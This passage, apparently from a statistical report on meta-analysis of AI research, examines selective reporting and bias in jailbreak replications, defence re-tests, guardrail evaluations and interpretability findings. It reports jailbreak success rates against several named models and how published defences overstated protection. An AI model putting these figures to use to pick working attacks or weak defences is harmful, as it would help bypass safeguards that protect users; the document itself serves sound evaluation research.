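When the bias comes from a lenient judge, reviewers can replace most of the opinion with measurement, and the correction is often too large to ignore. If the mean string-matching bias in a set of papers were only half of what Souly and colleagues measured, a reported success rate of 0.80 would still fall to 0.56. When the bias comes from an outdated model or a weak attack on a defence, assessors may disagree about its size by more than a factor of two. A reviewer could then report the pooled result under each assessor's estimates, as Turner and colleagues did, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends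 on whose opinion they accept.

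## Replications as a check on the published record

Selection models estimate selective reporting from the reported results themselves, and bias models rely on assessors or on errors measured in other studies. Replications, which repeat earlier studies, provide an outside check on both. If replicators report whatever they find, their results are free of the selective reporting that affected the originals. The average difference between the original results and the replications then shows how much selective reporting inflated the originals.

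### How a second result reveals the filter

In the earlier example of 10,000 hypothetical jailbreak studies, the true log odds ratio was 0.20, but the 3,389 reported results averaged 0.33 because researchers left out nine in ten of the non-significant results. Suppose other teams repeat each reported study with the same sample size and report every outcome. Their results will average 0.20, so a reader can estimate the true effect without modelling which results went unreported.

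The pairs of results also show how strong the filter was. Each original and each replication had the same 26.5% chance of being significant.

| | Pairs if researchers had reported everything | Pairs after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Both significant | 704 | 704 |
| Only the original significant | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Only the replication significant | 1,950 | 195 |
| Neither significant | 5,396 | 540 |

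Without a filter, the two middle rows are equal, because an original and its replication differ only in which came first. With the filter, the ratio between the rows is ten to one, so a significant result must have been ten times as likely to be reported as an insignificant one.

Andrews and Kasy prove a general version. Let $f(a,b)$ be the density of pairs in which the original found $a$ and the replication found $b$, and let $w$ be the selection function. Then

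$$\frac{f(b,a)}{f(a,b)} = \frac{w(b)}{w(a)}$$

The replication method allows true effects to vary between studies in any way, because an original and its replication share the same true effect. Comparing precise studies with imprecise ones, however, works only if true effects are unrelated to precision. The equation also gives a partial check on its own assumptions, because for any three results, the ratio for the first and third must equal the ratio for the first and second times the ratio for the second and third.

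Replicators often use larger samples than the original team, which breaks the symmetry. Andrews and Kasy show that the argument still works if the estimates are normally distributed with known standard errors. They also cover the case where researchers decide what to report partly based on results they never publish, which is a problem for ordinary selection models. In that case, we can't fully recover the selection function from replications, but we can still learn how original results are distributed around each true effect, which is enough to correct a single paper's estimate.

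This method produced the earlier estimate that non-significant results in economics experiments were 2.9% as likely as significant ones to be reported. Andrews and Kasy found similarly strong selection in experimental psychology.

A more popular measure is the share of significant findings that are significant again when someone repeats the study. In the jailbreak example, it is 704 out of 2,654, or 27%. It would also be 27% if researchers had reported everything, because selective reporting removes only original results that weren't significant. A low share may just mean that the studies were small.

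These comparisons require replications that were reported regardless of their results. Andrews and Kasy warn that this condition may fail outside systematic projects, for instance if journals publish a replication only when it debunks the original. The gap between original and replicated results would then exaggerate how selectively the original results were reported.

### Meta-analyses against preregistered replications

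Psychologists have run many large replications in which several laboratories follow one preregistered protocol, meaning a plan published before they collect data. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) found 15 topics with both a replication of this kind and a meta-analysis. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* that the meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect than the replication for 12 of the 15 topics, and that the meta-analytic estimates were on average nearly three times as large.

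Kvarven and colleagues also tried three corrections: PET-PEESE, a three-parameter selection model, and trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to make a lopsided funnel plot symmetrical. None brought the meta-analyses' estimates much closer to the replication results. This is discouraging for the methods in this report, since three parameters is the minimum that McShane and colleagues recommend. RoBMA, which averages over many models, did much better in its own 15 comparisons, though the evidence in them was usually inconclusive.

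Li and colleagues suggest that the corrections failed because each had to estimate how severe the selection was from the same small set of studies it was correcting. Selection may also not explain the whole threefold gap. A meta-analysis covers many populations and procedures, while a multi-laboratory replication usually standardises them, so the two can estimate different effects.

Their own method assumes a severity of selection instead of estimating it. It gives extra weight to published results of the kind researchers tend to leave out, as in the sensitivity analysis described earlier, and then forecasts what a planned replication will find. The forecast includes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new study's result 95% of the time. Such an interval has to cover the uncertainty in the pooled average, the heterogeneity and the new study's own chance error. With the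 usual normal approximation it is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE^2+\tau^2+s_{\text{new}}^2}$$

where $s_{\text{new}}$ is the standard error of the new study. For example, a reviewer who had seen only studies A and B would have a pooled estimate of −1.67, a standard error of 0.26 and no estimated heterogeneity. For a new study as precise as study C, the interval would run from −2.68 to −0.66. Study C actually found −0.4, so the reviewer would wrongly treat it as a surprise.

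Li and colleagues tested their forecasts in 81 simulated scenarios and on two replications of infant research, one with 104 sites and one with 33. They made the infant forecasts without looking at the replication results. Correcting for selection consistently reduced overestimation of effects and made the forecast intervals more accurate, especially when selection was severe. But under strong selection, the intervals still contained fewer than 95% of the results. No model reached 95% in the 33-site project, probably because the sites differed in unmeasured ways.

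Adding study characteristics through meta-regression helped only when they explained real differences in the effect and varied between the replication sites. The number of attempts would probably meet both conditions in a jailbreak forecast.

### Thirty jailbreaks, rebuilt

Jailbreak research has one large set of replications. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. One agent planned the program from the paper, a second wrote it, and a third checked the code against the plan. The researchers then ran each attack under the original paper's conditions, with the same target model and prompts and, where feasible, the same judge.

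Researchers rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers reported. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points. Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them. Recomputing them leaves the mean at +0.26 but raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9. If the attacks are independent, the standard error of the mean gap is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.7 to +3.2.

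The papers and the replicators both reported an average attack success rate of 84%, which is good news if taken at face value. For some groups of attacks, however, the replicators' success rates differed from the published ones.

| Attacks | Number | Mean gap, rebuilt minus reported |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | +0.3 |
| Original code available | 22 | +2.0 |
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 8 | −4.5 |
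| Reported rate of 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 |
| Reported rate below 90% | 15 | +3.7 |

We would expect the pattern in the last two rows even without selective reporting. Very high results are partly due to luck and have little room to rise, so they tend to fall in a replication, while lower results tend to rise.

Andrews and Kasy's comparison gives a more direct test. If researchers favour reporting success rates of at least 90%, more attacks should reach 90% only in the original paper than only when rebuilt. Six attacks did so only in the original paper and two only when rebuilt, which would make results of at least 90% three times as likely to be reported as lower ones. But with only eight attacks, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. At a threshold of 80%, the counts are one and two, which points the other way. These data are far too few to estimate how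 strongly reporting favours high success rates.

#### One-sided repairs

The mean gap also depends on a rule that could only raise it. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its paper's result, another AI agent looked for mistakes and patched the code, and the researchers kept the new version if it did at least as well. Six attacks went through this repair. Nobody looked for mistakes in the four attacks that scored more than 10 points above their papers' results.

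Before the repair, the six attacks had a mean gap of −16.2 points. Undoing the repair moves the mean for all 30 attacks to between −1.5 and −1.8, depending on whether the six attacks' mean gap after repair is −7.6, as Fang and colleagues report, or −5.7, as their table of success rates implies. Undoing the repair also spreads the results out, so the standard error rises to at least 1.8 points and the interval runs from roughly −5 to +2.

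That is probably too harsh, since some of the repairs must have fixed real coding errors. If the researchers had also repaired the four high results by as much, the mean would be about −1. The largest of those, at +20, came partly from retrying more persistently than the original did, which strengthened the attack but made the replication less faithful.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both from the paper alone and from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. The 4.5-point shortfall for attacks without public code may therefore reflect details missing from the papers, but those papers could also have reported inflated results.

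#### Errors that carry over

Reusing the original judge is the right way to check whether a result can be reproduced, but it also repeats the judge's mistakes. If a lenient judge added 15 points to a paper's success rate, it would add about 15 points to the rebuilt attack's rate too, leaving the gap between the two rates unchanged. A small gap is therefore no evidence against the kind of error that Souly and colleagues measured after they failed to reproduce a published jailbreak's reported success. Three of the 26 papers had used human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o. The gaps for those papers were −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points, but three papers are too few to show much.

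Choices between settings carry over to a replication in the same way. If a team published only the best of the nine PAIR configurations discussed earlier, the result would replicate easily, because that configuration does work that well. Replications under matched settings can reveal lucky seeds and lucky responses, but not a favourable choice of model, prompts or configuration.

#### Missing replications

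The replications may themselves have been selectively reported. Fang and colleagues say which papers were eligible (those reporting results on either of two common prompt sets) but not how many attacks they tried to rebuild. The software's PyPI page, *Jailbreak Foundry*, says that the system "successfully reproduced" 30 attacks but doesn't give the number of attempts either. It mentions a record of failed attacks only for a later tool that processes new papers automatically.

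Leaving out even a few failures would noticeably change the mean gap. If the team had attempted 35 attacks and omitted five that fell 30 points short, the mean gap for all 35 would be −4.1 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but a count of attempted attacks would show whether any were left out.

In a conference presentation, Fang and colleagues also describe spot checks of some of the code, including a manual comparison of four rebuilt attacks with the original code. All four passed, so at least those rebuilds seem faithful, though one still scored 13.5 points higher than its paper reported.

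#### The same attacks on newer models

Most of the 26 papers tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues also ran every attack on ten models, using the same prompt set and GPT-4o as the judge each time.

| Target model | Average success rate of the 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% |

On GPT-4o, the jailbreaks' average success rate is not far below the 84% reported in the papers. On GPT-5.1, which is itself no longer current, it is about 55 points lower. For readers interested in how well published jailbreaks work on recent models, this external bias is far larger than any inflation the matched replications could have detected.

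The averages also combine very different results. Against GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. The researchers kept each attack's original settings, so an attacker who adjusted them for the newer models would probably do better.

### Re-testing defences

Defences have fared worse than attacks when re-tested. When Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, attack success rates rose from near zero to above 90% for most of them. The new tests used stronger attacks than the original papers did, so the rise is little evidence of selective reporting and better evidence of the bias that comes from testing a defence against weak attacks.

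A defence can also get credit for safety that it didn't provide. Some developers put a guardrail, a separate program that blocks harmful requests, in front of a model that has its own safety training. Papers usually report how often the whole system refuses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two sources. A guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so they could count those messages and then count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. The guardrail's share is

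$$\frac{\text{guardrail blocks}}{\text{guardrail blocks}+\text{model refusals}}$$

They tested one guardrail with two open models, using 100 prompts for each combination of model and attack.

| What the guardrail could read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the request arrived through an input it doesn't check | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
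| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the third setting, the defence sees the plain version of a disguised request. Some evaluations allow this, but it can't happen in practice because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. In this experiment, giving the defence the plain version cut the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with another defence, which asks the model to check its own answers. Its largest measured benefit, a 63-point drop in attack success, shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant when they re-scored it using only what an attacker would send. Some of their other comparisons mixed data collected on different days, but when they repeated four of them in a single campaign, the plain request still exaggerated the benefit by 23 to 49 points.

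The error seems to come from software rather than carelessness. The defence's published code has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Four other published testing programs have a similar flaw. An independent team that reused the defence's code would get the same inflated benefit and could reasonably call the result a successful replication.

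Zhang and colleagues thought of the decomposition after collecting their first data, but then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations. A guardrail's share of refusals can still overstate its effect, because the model might have refused some of the same requests without it. In one comparison, a system with a guardrail that could read the request refused all 100 times, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. With a guardrail that couldn't read the request, the model refused 91 times by itself, so the first guardrail added only about nine refusals despite its 99% share.

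### Anchoring a selection model without replications

Most questions have no set of replications, but a reviewer may still find some evidence that selective reporting hasn't affected. Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026), in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, use information about untreated patients. A trial's control group shows how ill its patients were without the drug, and surveys or registries show how ill such patients usually are.

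Suppose a drug works better in severely ill patients. If trials that find large effects are more likely to be published, trials with severely ill patients will be too, so the control groups in published trials will be sicker than the surveys suggest. The size of that difference indicates how strong the selection for large effects was. This method only works if severity is related to the drug's effect, which the reviewer can check. Severity must also affect publication only through the reported effect and known features of the trial, which is much harder to check.

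Dan and colleagues tested the method on antidepressant trials, including unpublished ones that earlier researchers had tracked down. They fitted the model to the 71 published comparisons, leaving out the 12 unpublished ones, and checked the result against an estimate from all 83. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Plain pooling, published trials | 0.31 |
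| p-curve, published trials | 0.35 |
| PET, published trials | 0.03 |
| External anchor, published trials | 0.22 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.30) |
| All trials, including the hidden ones | 0.248 |

The anchored estimate is the closest to the full result of 0.248, and PET overcorrects badly. But a standard random-effects analysis of all 83 comparisons gives 0.285, and plain pooling is closer to that figure than the anchored estimate is. The anchor also came from the trials' own control groups, so the test didn't show how well an anchor from an independent survey would work.

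The method also adjusts for external bias by estimating the effect in a typical eligible patient. For drugs that lengthen sleep, correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect from 0.34 to 0.15, and adjusting to typical patients reduced it to −0.07, with an interval that included zero. For a group of blood-pressure drugs, there was almost no selection to correct, but adjusting to typical patients increased the estimated reduction from 6.9 to 11.6 mmHg. Dan and colleagues give no corrected estimate when the severity of illness is only weakly related to the effect, as it was for patients' ratings of their sleep quality.

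A jailbreak review could look for selection using the rate at which each target model answers harmful requests without any attack. Anyone can measure that rate, even on models that no published paper has tested. If attacks work better on models that already answer many such requests, and those models are overrepresented in published papers, that would be a sign of selection. This reasoning assumes that the rate affects publication only through the attack's success. That would be hard to defend, because journals may prefer attacks on well-protected models simply for being more impressive.

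## Interpretability findings, where the evidence is often an example

The jailbreak replications were possible because every paper reported a success rate that others could try to reproduce. Many interpretability papers report no comparable number and instead show one pattern of activity that seems to track a concept, or a diagram of the components that seem to perform a task. An example like this has no effect size or standard error, so a reviewer can't pool it with other results or correct it with a selection model or a bias model.

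Many of the examples come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature is active only when the text involves one particular concept. Other papers present circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a task.

To include such work in a meta-analysis, a reviewer needs a number that could have been unfavourable, such as how much the model's behaviour changes when researchers intervene on a feature, how much the method outperforms a random baseline, or what share of findings still hold when tested against a control.

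### Intervening on a feature

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked the model's features by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer, then switched some off. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. This increase is a log odds ratio of 0.23, which a reviewer could pool if the researchers repeated the test on enough prompts to get a standard error.

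Guo and colleagues disclose that they wrote the rule for picking this example after seeing their main results, so the example doesn't show how often association misleads, but the main results do. Across four model-autoencoder pairs, the researchers switched off single features and checked whether two methods had predicted the direction of the change. Predictions from gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to small changes in its activity, were right 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for predictions from association. The association method did worse than guessing, perhaps because it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive at the end of the prompt.

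The association between a model's internal activity and its behavior is a different estimand from the effect of changing that activity. Guo and colleagues prove that data on the association can't, in general, determine even the sign of the effect, because ordinary prompts show how a model responds only to the patterns of activity they produce. A paper that reports only associations therefore has a large external bias for a reader who wants to control a model.

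Researchers usually report intervention effects without a measure of uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) supplies confidence intervals that stay valid even if researchers check the results as they arrive and use them to decide when to stop. Some apparent differences between methods turned out to have no statistical support.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Most of the popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, have produced plausible explanations of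 networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real BERT did significantly better than the copies. Random layers preserve much of the information already in the words. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a test on the locations of places, the last layers of another model easily beat its randomised versions, so some results do pass this comparison.

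The test is simple to run:

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1+\text{number of random networks}}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048.

Automated scores have the same problem. A common way to score a feature is to have a language model describe it and then check how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features from randomised models often scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models they tested. The scores did not reflect that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few.

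Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead.

| Measure | Autoencoder with random parts | Fully trained autoencoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
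| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.01 |

The number to pool is the gain of 0.03 over the baseline, not the interpretability score of 0.90. The gain has no usable standard error, because the interpretability scores come from a single run. The small gains also don't prove that trained features are meaningless. The baselines kept one part random or nearly random and trained the rest, and the trained part may have learned a lot.

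*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would specify what it estimates, report its uncertainty and test it against stated alternatives, such as a random network. This wouldn't always produce a single answer, because several explanations can fit equally well. The paper's example is a network that copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If either node is switched off, the other still produces the right output, so a search for the smallest circuit that produces it can return either one. More data of the same kind won't settle the question. Forcing each node to 1 in turn when the input is 0 does settle it, because the output changes both times, which shows that both nodes belong in the explanation.

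### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search. They used three small language models and three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1, and two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 score 0.54.

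| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Examples resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Resampling here means the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the original examples and allows repeats. Each draw omits about 37% of those examples, which may partly explain why resampling gave the least stable circuits. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because one task had no paraphrased version. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap draws.

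Changing the analysis settings had a larger effect. On the task with years, two reasonable settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were shared (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs. A reviewer could pool those error rates, but it would be wrong to count the circuits as two discoveries of the same mechanism. Readers of a paper that shows only one circuit can't tell that the other exists.

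### Steering that works on average

A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make some behaviour more likely. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as accepting changes to its goals. The researchers built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt and measured how far each vector moved the model towards the intended answer.

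All seven kinds of prompt had a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt. This share also varied from 3% to 50% between question sets, and some kinds of prompt had a negative average effect on the six worst sets.

An average and a few chosen examples can hide all of this. If the effects on individual questions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

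$$\text{share that moves the wrong way} = \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

When steering backfires on 35% of questions, the average effect is only 0.39 standard deviations. With 500 test questions, the standard error is 0.045 standard deviations, so the average is more than eight standard errors from zero. By the best-of-$k$ formula, the question where steering works best would show an effect of about 3.4 standard deviations, nearly nine times the average. A paper could accurately report the highly significant average and print that question as an illustration, and its readers would have no reason to suspect that steering backfires on a third of the questions.

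Pooling studies wouldn't reveal these reversals either, because they happen within each study and don't show up as heterogeneity between studies. A reviewer would need the standard deviation across questions, or the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

That share may be partly predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same model and question sets, found that steering is more reliable when the training examples all shift the model's activity in similar directions. Researchers can check how similar the directions are before testing a vector, and a reviewer could use that similarity as a covariate.

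### A control with one seed

Controls have chance error too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after seeing "A B" and later "A" again, it predicts "B". To check whether the chosen heads mattered, Xu switched them off and compared the result with switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

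Pythia 1B got 4.05% of the predictions right with all its heads working and none right with 11 chosen heads removed. With a random set of heads removed as a control, it got 36.05% right, so removing parts of the model seemed to make it about nine times as accurate. Xu then repeated the control with eight other random sets, each picked using a different seed.

| Model | All heads working | First seed | Average of eight other seeds | Range of those eight |
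|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

For Pythia 1B, the average over the eight seeds has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so removing random heads has no clear effect on accuracy. With the first seed, the gap between the control and the chosen heads appeared to be 36 points, compared with about 8 for the other seeds. With only the lowest seed, the gap would have been 0.65 points, and the chosen heads would have seemed hardly more important than random ones. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the 36% and found none. A team that stopped at the first seed might have reported discovering heads that suppress copying.

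This seems to be bad luck rather than selective reporting, since Xu used the same seed for every control and published the repeats. Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate otherwise. This saves computing time, but a control that comes out near the expected value by chance is never rerun. Researchers rebuilding jailbreaks made a similar mistake when they repaired only the ones that scored too low. Xu could tell that one seed was enough for OLMo 1B only after running the others.

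### Thousands of candidate features

Suppose a researcher tests 32,768 features for an association with sentiment, and none of them has one. At the usual 5% level, about 1,640 will look significant anyway, and the best few will look convincing in a figure. One solution to this multiple-testing problem is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features the researcher selects.

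Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it was generated without looking at the sentiment labels, so it can't tell us anything about sentiment that the real features don't. A regression then predicts sentiment from the features and their knockoffs together, and each feature gets a score:

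$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$$

Here $b_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde b_j$ is its knockoff's. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features score $t$ or more. The method selects every feature that scores at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

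$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to 512 features of a small language model, with a target of 10%, and selected 129. Meeting that target means that at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by at least the threshold margin. The method adds one to that count before dividing by the number selected, so 11 features give 12/129, or 9.3%, while 12 would give 13/129, just over 10%.

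If the assumptions hold, we should expect no more than about 13 of the 129 to be false. This is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so any one list could contain more. The procedure assumes a known distribution for the features, but Enkhbayar uses a normal approximation for features that are often exactly zero.

The method limits false positives, not missed features, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious. The 25% survival rate also can't be assumed to hold for the whole autoencoder, because Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of its 32,768 features, and rarer features may be relevant more or less often. Selecting features by activity didn't use the sentiment labels, so it shouldn't raise the error rate.

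Knockoffs also can't show that a feature affects the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors doesn't test the effect of an intervention. Even an untrained network might pass a knockoff test, because some of its features do vary with the sentiment of the text.

### What one example can prove

Researchers who publish examples can reply that they claim only that something exists. For some purposes that is enough. One successful jailbreak shows that a model can be jailbroken, and one circuit that performs a task refutes the claim that no such circuit could form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, because that work is meant to suggest hypotheses.

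But anyone can read a jailbroken response and see that it is harmful, whereas the meaning of a feature is an interpretation. Random networks also yield features that look interpretable, so an example needs a control before it can show even that the model has a feature with that meaning.

A single example gives almost no information about how common something is. If a researcher searches 32,768 features and finds one genuine feature, the share of genuine features is at least 0.003% and could be as high as 100%. If the researcher examines 100 randomly chosen features and 60 are genuine, the share is probably between 50% and 70%. Heap and colleagues scored random samples of 100 features from each of their autoencoders.

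Outsiders can rarely tell whether an example is typical. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". Several such explanations are usually valid, and the researchers call one cherry-picked if it isn't the best by the provider's own criterion. But a provider can choose the criterion after seeing the options. In one example, the explanation that changes the fewest facts about the applicant includes changing her gender. An explanation that leaves gender out ranks first by overall distance, which is an equally standard criterion. Even auditors with full access to the procedure would struggle to detect the selection, so the researchers recommend constraining the procedure in advance.

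How often a finding holds across models also matters. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates claims about one model from claims about models in general, and tests the second kind on attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment. Across nine training seeds at each of four model sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied. Xu trained six copies of a small model on one task, and each learned it with a different set of heads. One copy relied on its first layer, while in the others the search picked out heads in the last few layers. A researcher who used a correct diagram of one copy's circuit to find the important heads in another would often look in the wrong place.

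## Combining both corrections in one meta-analysis

Selective reporting has usually affected which papers reach a reviewer, and many of those papers also contain systematic errors, so the reviewer needs to correct for both. Statisticians have mostly studied the two problems separately. Villner and Bottai, for example, leave publication bias out of their review of bias adjustment because other reviews already cover it. One model can include both corrections fairly easily, but applying them in the wrong order can make the estimate worse.

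### The joint model

The joint model adds one term to meta-regression:

$$y_i = \theta + \beta x_i + b_i + u_i + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is study $i$'s result and $\theta$ is the target effect. The covariate $x_i$ is a measured difference between studies, such as the number of attempts, and $b_i$ is the study's systematic error, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $v_i$. As before, $u_i$ is heterogeneity, with variance $\tau^2$, and $e_i$ is chance error, with variance $s_i^2$.

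Before any selection, $y_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta + \beta x_i + \mu_i$ and variance $s_i^2 + v_i + \tau^2$. If $g_i$ is its density, the density of reported results is

$$f_i(y \mid \text{reported}) = \frac{w(y/s_i)\, g_i(y)}{\int w(t/s_i)\, g_i(t)\, dt}$$

The selection function $w$ applies to $y$, the result with its bias included, because that is the number the researchers saw when they decided whether to publish. The combined model reduces to an ordinary selection model if all the biases are zero, and to a bias model if researchers report everything.

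### One example, corrected five ways

In the earlier example of a weak jailbreak, the true log odds ratio was 0.20, each study had a standard error of 0.15, and researchers reported one in ten non-significant results. Suppose every study also used a lenient judge that added 0.10 to its result.

The results now average 0.30 before selection, just above the significance threshold of 0.294. Of 10,000 studies, 5,160 are significant, compared with 2,654 when the judge was accurate. Researchers report all of these and 484 of the rest. The average reported effect is

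$$0.30 + 0.15 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.3986}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5160} \approx 0.395$$

which is almost twice the true effect.

| Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.395 |
| Subtract the bias only | 0.295 |
| Fit a selection model only | 0.30 |
| Subtract the bias, then fit a selection model with the usual threshold | 0.32 |
| Joint model | 0.20 |

Either correction alone removes about half of the error. Subtracting the bias and then fitting a selection model gives 0.32, which is worse than leaving out the selection model.

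This happens because subtracting 0.10 from every result also moves the real threshold, from 0.294 to 0.194, while the selection model still assumes that it is at 0.294. Of the 5,644 reported results, 2,506 lie between those two values. Researchers reported all of them because they were significant as published, but the model treats them as non-significant results that got past the filter. It concludes that researchers are 1.4 times as likely to report a non-significant result as a significant one, and it raises the estimate to compensate. (If the software doesn't allow ratios above 1, the estimate stays at 0.295.)

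The reviewer can avoid this by fitting the selection model to the results as reported and subtracting the bias afterwards. If the expected bias varies between studies, the reviewer can subtract each study's bias first, as long as they also shift its threshold from $1.96\,s_i$ to $1.96\,s_i - \mu_i$. This is equivalent to the joint model.

### When the filter favours biased studies

Mathur (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis for the interactive effects of internal bias and publication bias*, points out that selecting for significant positive results also selects for studies with more internal bias. Published studies are therefore more biased than all the studies that researchers ran, taken together.

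Suppose that half of the jailbreak studies use an accurate judge and the other half use a lenient one that adds 0.20. The average bias is still 0.10. But researchers report 78% of the studies with the lenient judge and 34% of the others, so the lenient judge appears in 70% of published studies. A reviewer who measured the judge's errors in published papers would find an average bias of 0.14. Correcting for selection gives 0.30, and subtracting 0.14 from that gives 0.16, which is too low.

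Mathur's method avoids this by using separate biases for the results that researchers favour and those they don't. It extends the reweighting formula from the earlier sensitivity analysis. For equally precise studies,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{n_F(\bar y_F - b_F) + \eta\, n_U(\bar y_U - b_U)}{n_F + \eta\, n_U}$$

where $F$ marks the favoured results, $U$ marks the others, and favoured results are $\eta$ times as likely to be reported. In this example, the average bias is 0.148 among the significant published results and 0.049 among the non-significant ones. With those values and $\eta = 10$, the formula returns 0.20.

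The free R package *multibiasmeta* (Mathur and Braginsky, 2023) does this calculation for any selection ratio and pair of biases the reviewer enters. It can also calculate how large the bias would have to be to explain the whole effect. With tenfold selection, an average bias of 0.30 would be enough here.

### What published results can't settle

The reviewer in these examples knew the size of the bias. The next table returns to the case where every study has the same bias and shows which true effects are compatible with a reported average of 0.395.

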